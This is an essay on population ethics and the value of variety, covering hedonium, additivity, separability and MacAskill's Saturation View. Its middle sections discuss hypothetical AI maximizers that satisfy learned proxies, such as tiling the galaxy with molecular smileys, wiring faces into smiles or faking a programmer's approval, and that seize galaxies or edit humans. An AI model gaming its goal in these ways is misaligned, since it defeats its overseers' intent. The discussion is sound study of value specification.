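Hedonists deliberately leave novelty out of their theory of value, along with everything else except pleasure. In 2022 a critic of hedonic utilitarianism argued that the theory doesn't recommend creating as many happy lives as possible, although utilitarians often describe their ideal future that way. At present, only creatures with lives can feel pleasure, so we can increase it only by improving those lives or creating more of them. People who could build any kind of mind would have other ways to increase it.

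For example, they could simulate the mental state of a man about to propose to his girlfriend, add the experience of hearing her say yes, and run the two on a loop. This would probably take far less computation than simulating the whole relationship before each proposal, and it would require neither a real girlfriend nor a marriage afterwards. If an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold turned out to feel the most pleasure per unit of computation, a hedonist would have to fill the universe with copies of that experience.

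The critic also warns hedonists not to assume that the minds would have company. Online games slow down when many players gather in one place, because each player's computer has to keep track of all the others. Similarly, a thousand minds that all knew one another would need 999,000 mental models of other minds between them, while a thousand Robinson Crusoes on separate islands would need only models of trees and rocks. Even if the Crusoes were somewhat less happy, the same computing power might support so many more of them that they produced more pleasure in total.

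A hedonist might reply that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require plans, beliefs and a sense of time, in which case a universe full of pleasure would also be full of something like lives. The critic answers with the analogy of someone who says that economic output is what matters fundamentally, but admits that they would stop pursuing it if it no longer went with people's welfare. That person evidently cares about welfare, whether or not output and welfare actually diverge. Similarly, someone who would refuse to create the butterfly universe if it were the most pleasant one available doesn't really think that only pleasure matters.

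This is a good argument against people who came to hedonism by imagining happy lives, but it doesn't work against someone who would accept the butterflies. Hedonists could also say that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life. They would then have to explain what the rest of the life contributes, and would struggle to maintain that pleasure is the only good thing.

One hedonistic utilitarian called this the most compelling criticism they had come across, but still thought the butterfly was the wrong picture. They expected a mind's pleasure to grow more than proportionally with the computing resources it uses. The best future would then contain large, interconnected minds with immensely rich experiences, rather than isolated minds repeating a simple pleasure. Trammell's work on the size of experiences suggests that nobody knows whether pleasure grows this way. Even if it does, that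 would be a reason to make minds larger, but not to make them different from one another.

The same person said they would think for a long time before turning the universe into hedonium, and wouldn't impose a future that their fellow altruists rejected, even if they were certain of their own morality. A human hedonist can choose this restraint, but an AI whose only goal is to maximize pleasure would show it only when restraint produced more pleasure.

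### The dispute over smiling faces

An AI could also go wrong by learning a goal that fits every example people have given it and still differs from the goal they had in mind. Some years before he wrote about boredom, Yudkowsky had argued about this with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001, Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness penalised them.

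Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that this was absurd, because anyone able to build a superintelligence could make it recognise human expressions better than people do, and it would not be "fooled" by microscopic pictures.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answers that the AI could tell a molecular smiley from a human face, but might still put both in the category it had learned to value. Suppose its teachers label training pictures of smiling people as smiles, and pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car as something else. A rule that counts only human smiles fits all these labels, but so does a rule that also counts molecular smileys. The training examples can't determine which rule the AI will learn, because none of them is a molecular smiley.

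There are 2^65,536 black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the number of possible rules for sorting them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to the power of that number. A learner has to be biased toward some rules before it sees any examples, and its biases may not match ours.

Yudkowsky mentions another thing the AI would never have met in training, a tiny agent with a happiness counter set to a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Armstrong began his discussion of hedonium with a very similar program. An AI that learned about happiness from humans would have no example of whether such a program is happy. If its rule classified the program as happy, the AI could fill the universe with these counters and treat its goal as achieved.

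Even if the AI learned the right category and valued exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, Yudkowsky thinks it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. In 2004 Hibbard changed his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the AI's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce things resembling a programmer who says "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, since hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

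Hibbard seems to have changed his mind about at least part of this. His web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", from September 2012, among his writings. That December he became a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded.

### Whether a trained AI would leave something out

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) doubts that an AI would make the mistake in Yudkowsky's boredom example. She writes that you could just as well call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But programs that learn from thousands of photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace suspects that in 2009, writing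 values down seemed closer to how people planned to give them to an AI.

She also distinguishes between removing a component of value and getting its weight slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's examples all involve removing a component, and she can't think of a slight difference that would be catastrophic. She asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy than it should.

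The example with five components supports her. If value is the product of the amounts, leaving out any component reduces the value to zero. But an AI that favours one component a little too much, giving it 24 units and the others 19 each, still achieves about 98% of the possible value.

Yudkowsky and Soares now concede part of the point. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement to their book, they repeat the story of an AI that lacks only a preference for novelty, but say they don't consider it plausible, because engineers skilled enough to give an AI every other human value would almost surely be able to stop it before they finished. They use the story only to show that an AI could share many of our values and still produce a terrible future.

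Defenders of the fragility argument have also criticised the comparison with faces. They argue that people ask an image generator for a typical face, whereas a maximizer would look for the most face-like thing possible, which we might not recognise as a face. One machine-learning researcher replied that some generators can produce their single most probable face, and it looks normal. Both can be right, because they are describing different operations. A generator's most probable image is near the middle of its training data, while an image that gets the highest possible score from a face detector can be very far from any photograph.

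The same difference matters for hedonium. An AI that had learned about pleasure from humans might describe a walk on a beach if you asked it for a pleasant afternoon. If it searched all possible arrangements of matter for the one that scored highest per joule on its idea of pleasure, it might find the butterfly or the happiness counter. Grace's argument is reassuring about the description but much less so about the search, and the molecular smiley is a better example of the danger than missing boredom.

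People who disagree about the danger of AI agree that today's systems don't look much like maximizers of a single quantity. Yudkowsky and Soares call their cheesecake example a simplification, and in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* they expect the preferences of real AIs to be "wildly complex" and only loosely related to what developers trained them for. They add that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay responding to their book, presents current systems as more reassuring. It argues that if these systems behave acceptably in new situations because of a tangle of strange drives, more powerful ones may do so too. But current systems operate under human supervision and with limited resources, so their behavior is weaker evidence of what an AI would do with a galaxy. Complex preferences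 also don't guarantee a varied universe. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants 200 different things and adds them up into a score. If each copy of some intricate object added the same amount to that score, and no other use of resources did better, the AI would still fill the universe with copies.

### What the paperclip maximizer takes for granted

Carlsmith suggests that small errors might matter because two measures of value can agree closely over the options people usually face but diverge when someone searches a far larger range. He quotes an example from Scott Alexander, in which utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, however, utilitarianism leads to a universe tiled with rats on heroin, and religious morality leads to people singing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith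 doesn't think this proves that any error ruins everything, since someone would first have to explain when and why the two measures diverge.

He has also questioned the paperclip maximizer as a picture of an AI with the wrong values. The maximizer has only one goal and values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first, but an AI with the wrong values needn't be like that. It might instead get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, and it would then have much less to gain by seizing the galaxies. Similar goals also don't always conflict. For example, someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be entirely satisfied with a universe of paperclips.

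Carlsmith points out that a universe filled with a pattern that never repeats might be no better than one filled with paperclips. An AI could cover the galaxies with the digits of pi or with random static, neither of which settles into a repeating cycle, and the result would seem no more worthwhile. The paperclip example can obscure this because paperclips are identical and boring, which makes it easy to suppose that this is what would be wrong with a universe full of them.

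So a lack of variety can't be the main thing wrong with the paperclips. A more obvious fault is that nobody in that universe enjoys anything. Hedonium is also repetitive, but it avoids this fault if it really feels good. Someone who cares a lot about variety can therefore consider hedonium a terrible waste and still think it far better than paperclips. A person who cares only about preventing suffering might value hedonium, paperclips and bare rock about equally, as long as none of them contained any pain.

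Carlsmith thinks an AI with modest appetites might also be safe to live with if it cared a little about what others value. Forethought estimates that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, so even a billionth would be 20 galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt we could count on getting them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that a slight concern for people would mix with the AI's other preferences, so it might keep humans but edit them to suit those preferences. It might also count every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

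### When people disagree about what to leave out

Yudkowsky describes boredom as a human value, but people differ greatly in how easily they get bored. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* noted that some people can enjoy playing Mario Kart thousands of times, while others must have the newest Final Fantasy. Another reader saw no reason not to "collapse" into orgasmium once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

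Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a universe of repeated bliss. If Yudkowsky is right that omitting boredom destroys almost all value, these friends are, from his point of view, not much better than paperclip maximizers. They might change their minds if they thought about it for long enough, or Yudkowsky might. Carlsmith calls the hope that people's values would converge a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

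If every small difference in values were enough to ruin the future, you couldn't trust anyone but yourself with it. You couldn't trust yourself for long either, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But he uses it to show that an argument against trusting AIs may also count against trusting other people, unless there is a limit to how small a difference can ruin the future.

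Hedonists could have the same problem with one another. Yudkowsky once wrote that if you had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting over the exact definition of pleasure, with one faction wanting "hedonium-1" and another "hedonium-2". How much each faction would lose if the other got its way depends on what they disagree about. If one prefers slightly more excitement and the other slightly more calm, each might think the other's hedonium almost as good as its own. But if they disagree about whether a mind without memory can feel anything, one faction will think a universe full of such minds is blissful, and the other will think it contains no feeling at all.

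## Which assumptions force a uniform future, and who makes them

Total hedonists and Yudkowsky disagree about additivity, the assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of the values its parts have on their own. If every copy of a pattern also uses the same amount of resources, additivity is enough to make one repeated pattern the best use of the universe. But copies are also better under some theories that reject additivity.

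### Additivity and separability

Under total utilitarianism, a world of three people with welfare levels of 10, 9 and 8 has a value of 27, and each person's contribution doesn't depend on who else exists. Other additive theories convert welfare into value before adding. A critical-level view with a threshold of 5 subtracts 5 from each person's welfare, for a total of 12. Prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. One version adds the square roots of people's welfare, which gives just under 9.

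An additive theory could give a philosopher's pleasure twice the weight of a butterfly's. A maximizer will still copy the pattern with the most value per unit of resource, as long as each philosopher adds the same amount however many others there are.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, isn't additive. Adding a fourth person with a welfare of 8 to the world above lowers the average from 9 to 8.75, but adding the same person to a world where everyone has a welfare of 5 raises it.

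Average utilitarianism also violates separability, the assumption that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) illustrates this with a family. A parent can spend money on a disabled child, which gives the parent a welfare of 6 and the child 5. Or the parent can have a second child and spend the money on that one, which gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead and whose welfare is the same either way.

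The totals for the family are 11 and 12, so total utilitarianism favours having the second child, whatever Euclid's life was like. On the average view, the choice depends on Euclid's welfare. If it was 4, the averages are 5 and 4, and the parent should help the first child. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, and the parent should have the second child. It seems absurd that a parent would need to study ancient history to make this decision.

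Blackorby and colleagues also imagine colonists on a distant planet who have lost contact with Earth. If separability holds, the colonists can decide what is best for their colony without knowing whether anyone on Earth is still alive.

But nobody can value variety for its own sake and keep separability. Suppose a blue life and a green life have the same welfare, and you think one of each is better than two blues or two greens. When you compare one of each with two blues, both options contain a blue life. Separability lets you ignore it, so green must be better than blue. When you compare one of each with two greens, you can ignore the shared green life, so blue must be better than green, which contradicts the first result.

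MacAskill accepts this consequence. In his essay for Forethought, he imagines that trillions of perfect replicas of an ancient Egyptian society have already existed, and that we could create either another one or some new form of life. He finds it quite natural to think that the past matters to this choice.

He connects separability with two ways of understanding utilitarianism. Both start from the idea that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. The approach that the philosopher John Broome calls "disuniting" counts each moment of experience separately, which leads naturally to total utilitarianism. A "uniting" approach, which fits MacAskill's suggestion that we are all living one life, allows that what happens in one life can affect the value of another.

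The uniting approach doesn't always favour variety, though. Someone who has read *Moby Dick* may get more from *Oliver Twist* than from rereading *Moby Dick*, but someone happily married for ten years usually wants another ten years with the same person. If we judged the universe as one long life, we might want people to differ in some ways and be alike in others.

### An attempt to prove that value adds up

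Some supporters of hedonium have tried to derive additivity from two premises. The first is that any reason to prefer one scenario to another must be a difference between them. The second is that a complete description of every conscious experience is a complete description of reality, so any difference that matters must show up in the experiences. They conclude that one experience can't affect how much another is worth, because the interaction would be something beyond the experiences. The best future would then be the one with the greatest sum of valence.

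The conclusion doesn't follow, because variety is a pattern among the experiences and so is still a fact about them. In the supporters' own example of two ten-second trips, a complete description of one trip lists a beach and a waterfall, and a complete description of the other lists only the beach. Anyone with both lists can see that the first trip is more varied. The sum of valence is the same kind of fact, since no single moment contains it.

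The premises show at most that two scenarios containing exactly the same experiences are equally good. MacAskill could accept that, because he suggests that a world's value may depend only on facts about the beings in it who have welfare, including how much they differ from one another. To rule out variety as a source of value, the supporters would have to add that only facts about individual experiences can matter, which is what they set out to prove.

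The argument has another gap. It gives each moment a number by asking which moments you would rather live again, but your answers only rank the moments. Suppose you prefer moment A to moment B, and B to C. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit your preferences, but so do 9, 4 and 1. With the first set, one A and one C total 4, the same as two Bs. With the second set, one A and one C total 10, while two Bs total 8. An arbitrary choice of numbers can therefore change which future has the greatest sum.

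We might be able to assign values to moments by asking about gambles. If you are indifferent between moment B and an even chance of moment A or moment C, then B's value is halfway between theirs. But this only shows how you choose a single moment, not whether two moments together are worth the sum of their separate values.

### Why copies can win without any addition

MacAskill has a short proof that copies of the best life are better than a mixture. Instead of adding up welfare, it uses two principles that nearly all prominent theories of population ethics satisfy. Under the Pareto principle, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Under anonymity, two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of beings at each welfare level.

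Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo lead very different lives, at welfare levels of 10, 9 and 8. If we raise Ben and Cleo to 10 and change nothing else, the result is better by the Pareto principle. A world containing three exact copies of Ada's life also has three people at 10, so by anonymity it is equally good as this improved world. The world of three copies is therefore better than the original one.

Average utilitarianism isn't additive, but it also ranks the three copies higher, because the average rises from 9 to 10. Egalitarian theories that subtract a penalty for inequality give the same ranking, since the copies have more welfare and no inequality. Additivity is therefore sufficient for preferring copies but not necessary.

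The proof needs a stronger principle than anonymity, namely that nothing about the three lives matters except their welfare. Anonymity requires only that it not matter whether Ada has the best life and Ben the second best, or the other way round. That sounds fair, and someone who values variety can accept it, because the same kinds of life exist either way.

Blackorby and colleagues show how to get from the weaker version to the stronger one. Their Pareto principle has an extra clause, that two worlds are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. If Ada, Ben and Cleo each have a welfare level of 10 in both worlds, but lead different lives in one and identical lives in the other, the clause implies that the two worlds are equally good. Anyone who thinks that variety, art or wilderness has value of its own has to reject this clause.

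They may have to reject the main part of Pareto too. Ben and Cleo might reach 10 by living exactly as Ada does. Both would be better off and nobody would be worse off, but all the variety would be gone.

If copies count for less, a lifeboat that can save either eleven identical people or ten different ones could be required to save the ten. It seems wrong to let the eleven drown because they are alike, since each has as much to lose as anyone else. MacAskill can avoid this result because he thinks a second copy of someone is worth almost as much as the first, and that the reduction becomes large only with enormous numbers of copies.

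The proof also assumes that Ben and Cleo can have lives as good as Ada's without using more resources. If better lives use more resources, Pareto and anonymity don't always favour uniformity. The philosopher Ted Sider described a theory called geometrism, which gives full weight to the welfare of the best-off person and progressively less to everyone below. Suppose the second person counts half as much as the first, the third half as much as the second, and so on. Suppose also that each life uses 10 units of resource plus the square of its welfare, and that 145 units are available. The best plan is then one life with a welfare of 10 and one with a welfare of 5, for a total value of 12.5. Two equal lives would each have a welfare of about 7.9, for a total value of about 11.9.

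Geometrism satisfies both principles but recommends an unequal pair. Few people would adopt it to avoid a uniform future, because it favours inequality among good lives, and the only difference it introduces is that some people are worse off.

### What remains if separability is true

If separability is true, very few theories are left that rank worlds by welfare alone. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, use a theorem to identify them. In addition to separability, anonymity and Pareto, they assume continuity, which means tiny changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. They also assume that at least one population could gain a person at some welfare level without the world becoming better or worse.

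The only theories that satisfy all these conditions rank worlds by the sum of g(u) − g(α) over everyone who ever lives. Here u is a person's lifetime welfare, α is a fixed threshold, and g is a continuous function that rises with welfare. If g leaves welfare unchanged and α is zero, the result is total utilitarianism. A higher α gives a critical-level view, and using a function such as the square root for g gives a prioritarian one.

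Suppose that adding a person at welfare c to one population makes the world neither better nor worse. Separability means that the people already there don't affect the comparison, so adding someone at c to any other population must also make no difference. The threshold c is therefore the same for every population. Separability also means that the ranking of populations of equal size must depend on a sum.

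The remaining theories are all additive, so under each of them the best use of interchangeable resources is to copy whichever life contributes most per unit. That life can differ greatly from one theory to another. Under a theory that subtracts a threshold of 10 from each life's welfare, a mind with a welfare of 2 counts as −8, and a universe full of such minds is worse than an empty one.

Blackorby and colleagues prefer a positive threshold because it avoids the "repugnant conclusion", Derek Parfit's name for the result that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. But a positive threshold can rank a world that contains only suffering above one where everybody has a life worth living. With a threshold of 30, one person with a welfare of −30 counts as −60, while four people with a welfare of 10 each count as −80 in total.

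Economists have reached similar theories from other starting points. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) assumed only that the welfare of the dead is irrelevant to choices about the living and the unborn. Their assumptions also rule out discounting future welfare. Pearce rejects discounting too when he argues that classical utilitarians should work towards a distant utilitronium shockwave. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) presents a newer derivation that covers choices under risk and is meant to rest on weaker assumptions. These results strengthen the case for adding up people's welfare, but someone who values variety would deny that lifetime welfare is all that matters.

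### Average utilitarians in a large universe

An average utilitarian alone in an empty universe would have no reason to fill it with copies. Suppose again that an experience with a welfare of u uses 100 + u² units of resources, and that 10,100 units are available. A total utilitarian would make 50 minds at a welfare of 10. An average utilitarian would make one mind at a welfare of 100, and adding an identical mind would not raise the average.

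This changes if other people exist. Suppose there are twelve bystanders, each with a welfare of zero, whom neither plan affects. With the single mind, average welfare is 100/13, or about 7.7. With the 50 minds, it is 500/62, or about 8.1. The average utilitarian now chooses the 50 minds, as a total utilitarian would.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that this happens in general. If the unaffected population is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks options the same way as a critical-level view whose threshold is that population's average welfare. Adding one person to a huge population changes the average by roughly the difference between their welfare and the existing average, divided by the number of people. The divisor hardly changes between options, so we can rank the options by adding up the differences. Shulman had sketched a similar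 argument in a 2014 blog post.

Tarsney and Thomas show that a range of egalitarian theories come to agree with prioritarian ones in the same way. One exception is a theory that gives the worst-off person the most weight and reduces the weight by a fixed proportion at each step up the ranking. In a large world, it can imply that adding one excellent life does so much harm that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

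The real unaffected population is large by everyday standards. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. Even if each mammal counted for only a fiftieth as much as a person, the total would be equivalent to about 10¹⁶ people, a million times the number alive today.

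That isn't enough to settle what an average utilitarian should do with the galaxies, because Bostrom estimates that a spacefaring civilisation could support 10⁵² hundred-year digital lives. The unaffected population could exceed this only if there are many aliens. Tarsney and Thomas note that the whole universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach. If civilisations are scattered throughout it, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence. They admit that this is speculative.

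If they are right about the aliens, the best kind of hedonium for an average utilitarian depends on how happy the aliens are. In the example, the best intensity is 10 if the aliens' average welfare is zero, but about 101 if it is 50, because milder minds would then lower the average or barely raise it.

An average utilitarian could refuse to count anyone outside their own causal future. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people with the same theory and the same information could then work against each other. In their example, A first creates either one person at welfare 0, who will be gone before B's choice takes effect, or one person at −1, who will live later. B then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If A creates the person at 0, B ignores that person and creates the one at 6. If A creates the person at −1, B creates the three at 5, because the larger group does more to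 offset the −1 in the average. A therefore creates a miserable life to influence B, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

Tarsney and Thomas consider only theories that rank worlds by the number of beings at each welfare level. Such theories treat three different lives at welfare level 10 the same as three identical ones, so Tarsney and Thomas's argument doesn't show that someone who values variety will end up adding up the value of copies.

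### Repeating a community

One can also avoid endless copies of a single mind without giving up additivity. A reader of MacAskill's replies to his critics suggested that relationships might be part of welfare, and that a relationship with your own clone might be worth less than one with somebody different. Suppose a person has a welfare of 10 with a friend unlike themselves but only 6 with a copy of themselves. Two different people then total 20 and two copies total 12, so a total utilitarian would choose the different people.

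This doesn't violate separability. A life at a given level of welfare has the same value whoever else exists, but its level of welfare depends on who else exists. Removing someone's friend makes them worse off, whereas in the blue and green example we could remove a blue life without changing how well off anyone else was.

A maximizer would then repeat the whole community, as in the earlier example of minds that enjoy different companions. The reader thought that many copies of an improved Earth might be no worse than a more varied universe. MacAskill could object that the same loss would still occur at a larger scale, because nobody would ever live on another kind of planet that was 99.9% as good as the best one.

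The suggestion is also of limited use to hedonists. If only pleasure matters, a convincing simulation of a friend is as good as a friend, and may use fewer resources. A real community is necessary only if a person's welfare depends on something outside their own experience.

### What the critics add up

Yudkowsky's argument from boredom depends on rejecting additivity across copies. To conclude that a future of endless replays is worth almost nothing, he also needs something to compare it with.

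Suppose that only the first instance of each experience has value, and that this value is always 1. A future that repeats one experience a trillion times is worth 1, while a future with a trillion different experiences is worth a trillion. The repetitive future has lost nearly all the value it could have had, and the loss grows with every galaxy filled with copies. On this reading, Yudkowsky denies that copies add value but assumes that the values of different experiences add up. He could avoid the second assumption by claiming that repetition makes everything else worthless too, as if the total were multiplied by zero. He would then have to explain why a wonderful experience loses all its value when someone else also has it.

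The same issue arises for futures that aren't repetitive. Our descendants might fill one galaxy with varied and excellent lives and leave empty the roughly 20 billion others they could affect. If each of those galaxies would have added as much value as the first, they have achieved about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If each further galaxy would have added half as much as the one before, they have achieved half. Whether this future is a catastrophe or a fairly good result depends on how value adds up across galaxies.

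MacAskill instead measures losses against a fixed upper limit on value. He thinks even a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could fall far short of that limit if all those lives were descended from humans and none had minds like those of AIs or aliens. He still adds up the value of sufficiently different experiences, so a narrow range of lives can reach only a small part of the total.

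Carlsmith doesn't commit to any of these views. His point about the paperclip maximizer was only that an agent's values needn't be linear in resources, so twice as many resources needn't be worth twice as much to it. The table separates what each person states from what I infer.

| | What they state | What I infer |
|---|---|---|
| Total hedonist | The value of a future is the sum of its pleasure minus its pain. | Copies add up, and so do galaxies. |
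| Yudkowsky | A future that repeats one superb experience is worth almost nothing. | Copies don't add up, but new experiences probably do. |
| Carlsmith | An agent's values needn't be linear in resources. | He leaves open whether copies of a good experience add up. |
| MacAskill | Near-copies add less and less, and total value has an upper limit. | A uniform future loses more if there are more kinds of experience worth having. |

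Hedonists and their critics don't have to agree that the value of copies adds up, and Yudkowsky and MacAskill deny that it does. But hedonists and Yudkowsky both seem to assume that value keeps growing as long as someone fills more galaxies with the right things.

Without that assumption, the case for a hedonium shockwave is much weaker. In the earlier example, raising the probability of the shockwave by one in a billion was worth a million times as much as everything else humanity might do. If the value of bliss levels off, so that the shockwave is worth only twice as much as everything else, the same increase in probability is worth only two billionths as much as everything else.

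## The Saturation View, on which near-copies add less and less

William MacAskill's Saturation View is a theory of value on which each near-copy of a good experience adds slightly less value than the one before, and the total value of the copies never passes a fixed limit. MacAskill developed the idea with Christian Tarsney and published a draft through Forethought on 24 April 2026. In October 2026, Forethought's summary on the EA Forum still described a full paper by both of them as forthcoming, and no later version seems to have appeared since.

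The idea that repeated goods are worth less is much older than the Saturation View. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, quote Aquinas's remark that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not therefore better than an angel and a stone. They also imagine that the universe is about to vanish and that humanity can save three household objects in a capsule nobody will ever see. They would rather save a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups, and they think a second cup would add less value than the first.

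Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, applies the same thought to experiences. In his example, a society is sending out space colonies of a million people each, and it can send more if every colony grows from copies of the same million embryos. The colonists don't mind having duplicates, and the extra colonies increase total welfare. Livermore still sees a reason to prefer fewer colonies of different people. He leaves open how much welfare we should give up for variety, and MacAskill's formula is an attempt to answer that.

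### How the view values a world

An experience's type depends on features such as whether it is joyful or serene, visual or auditory, and simple or complex, but not on its welfare. The types form a landscape in which similar ones lie close together. Each good experience adds "intensity" to its own point in the landscape and, to a lesser extent, to the points nearby. At any point s, the intensity is

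I(s) = Σ uᵢ × κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ))

Here uᵢ is the welfare of experience i, tᵢ is its type, and d is the distance between that type and s. R sets how far the experience's influence reaches, and κ falls from 1 at the experience's own type to 0 at the edge of its reach.

MacAskill then converts intensity into value with a saturation function, φ, which rises ever more slowly and approaches 1 without reaching it. An integral adds up the results across the landscape:

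V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

I⁺ is the intensity from good experiences, and I⁻ the intensity from bad ones. The measure μ gives the size of each region, and C(s) sets how much value is available at each point.

MacAskill compares the landscape of possible experiences to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each experience sends current to the lamps above its own hue and nearby hues, but extra current makes less difference the brighter a lamp already is. The best world lights as much of the wheel as possible. Unlike under Unification, an exact copy adds almost as much as the original, and changing the colour of a background object hardly affects what the copy adds.

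MacAskill also favours "soft saturation", meaning that copies add up almost normally until there are a great many. One function that does this is φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k). If k is 10, it differs from simple addition by only about one part in 10,000 even halfway to the limit. He suggests that total utilitarianism might be roughly right for ordinary populations and fail only for extraordinary ones, as Newton's physics fails under extreme conditions. The general formula doesn't guarantee this agreement for ordinary populations, because an experience that lights twice the area of another can add twice as much value even if the two are equally good. MacAskill notes that rescaling κ could prevent this.

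### A landscape of nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid and the function φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Each of the eight outer cells represents a type of experience that is clearly good or clearly bad. The central cell holds every experience whose welfare is barely above or below zero. An outer experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, for a total of six cells if its type is in the middle of a side and four if it is in a corner. A barely good experience adds welfare only to the central cell.

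Suppose a civilisation makes copies of one side type, with a total welfare of W. Each of the six cells receives W/6, so the value of the world is 6 × (W/6)/(W/6 + 1), or 6W/(W + 6). This stays below 6 however large W becomes. If the civilisation instead makes all eight outer types, it spreads welfare across all nine cells, and the value can approach 9.

Variety usually reduces total welfare. Suppose the side type is the most efficient pattern, and spreading the same resources evenly over the eight outer types yields only 90% as much welfare. With W at 60, the varied world has 54 units of welfare, or 6.75 for each type. After each type shares its welfare with its neighbours, the central cell has an intensity of 11.25, each side cell has 6.75 and each corner has about 3.94. Applying φ gives each of these cells a value of about 0.92, 0.87 and 0.80 respectively, and the nine cells add up to 7.59.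 The uniform world has 60 units of welfare but a value of only 5.45.

| Welfare of the uniform world (W) | Value of copies of one side type | Value of 0.9W spread over eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.506 |
| 2.6 | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.59 |
| 6,000 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

The uniform world is better on this view when resources are scarce. At low intensities φ is nearly a straight line, so spreading the welfare around gains too little to make up for the lost 10%. The varied world becomes better when W is about 2.6, or nearly 7 with the softer function and k at 10. A maximizer following the Saturation View would therefore start by copying the most efficient pattern, as a total utilitarian would, and diversify later.

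Once W has reached 60, another unit of welfare of the same type adds about 0.008 to the world's value. A unit of the type on the opposite side adds about 0.43, more than fifty times as much. A varied world with a total welfare of 20 is worth slightly more than 6, so no number of copies of one pattern could match it.

In the toy model, though, two types are enough. Two types on opposite sides light all nine cells between them, and dividing the 54 units between those two gives a value of 7.61, slightly more than using all eight. MacAskill says the full theory would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience lighting only a tiny area. A maximizer would then have to make an enormous number of different patterns. It would still have little reason to vary the experiences within a small neighbourhood, so the best universe might consist of a great many different groups of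 near-identical experiences.

### Why put a limit on value

Someone can value variety without accepting a limit on the total value that copies of one pattern can produce. If φ were a logarithm, each copy would add less than the last, but enough copies could produce any amount of value. MacAskill prefers a limit mainly because it helps with two older problems for total utilitarianism.

One of them is the repugnant conclusion about lives barely worth living. In the toy model, barely good experiences light only the central cell, so any number of them is worth less than 1, while a single side experience with a welfare of 1.2 is worth 1. A total utilitarian would fill the universe with the pattern that gives the most pleasure per joule, even if it were barely pleasant. In the toy model, that universe would be worth less than the single side experience.

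The other problem is fanaticism, the willingness to give up something excellent for a tiny chance of something vastly better. Suppose someone could gamble the varied world, with its 54 units of welfare, on a 99.9% chance of multiplying that welfare by ten and a 0.1% chance of leaving nothing. A total utilitarian who maximizes expected value would accept this gamble and every later one on the same terms. After 50,000 gambles, the chance that anything is left is about 2 in 10²². In the toy model of the Saturation View, the first three gambles raise the expected value and the fourth lowers it, because by then more welfare can add almost no value.

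### Choosing what counts as similar

By default, MacAskill treats types, distances and the rest of his landscape "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". He doesn't derive the distances from psychology or neuroscience, so he has chosen the measure of similarity partly to give the verdicts he wanted.

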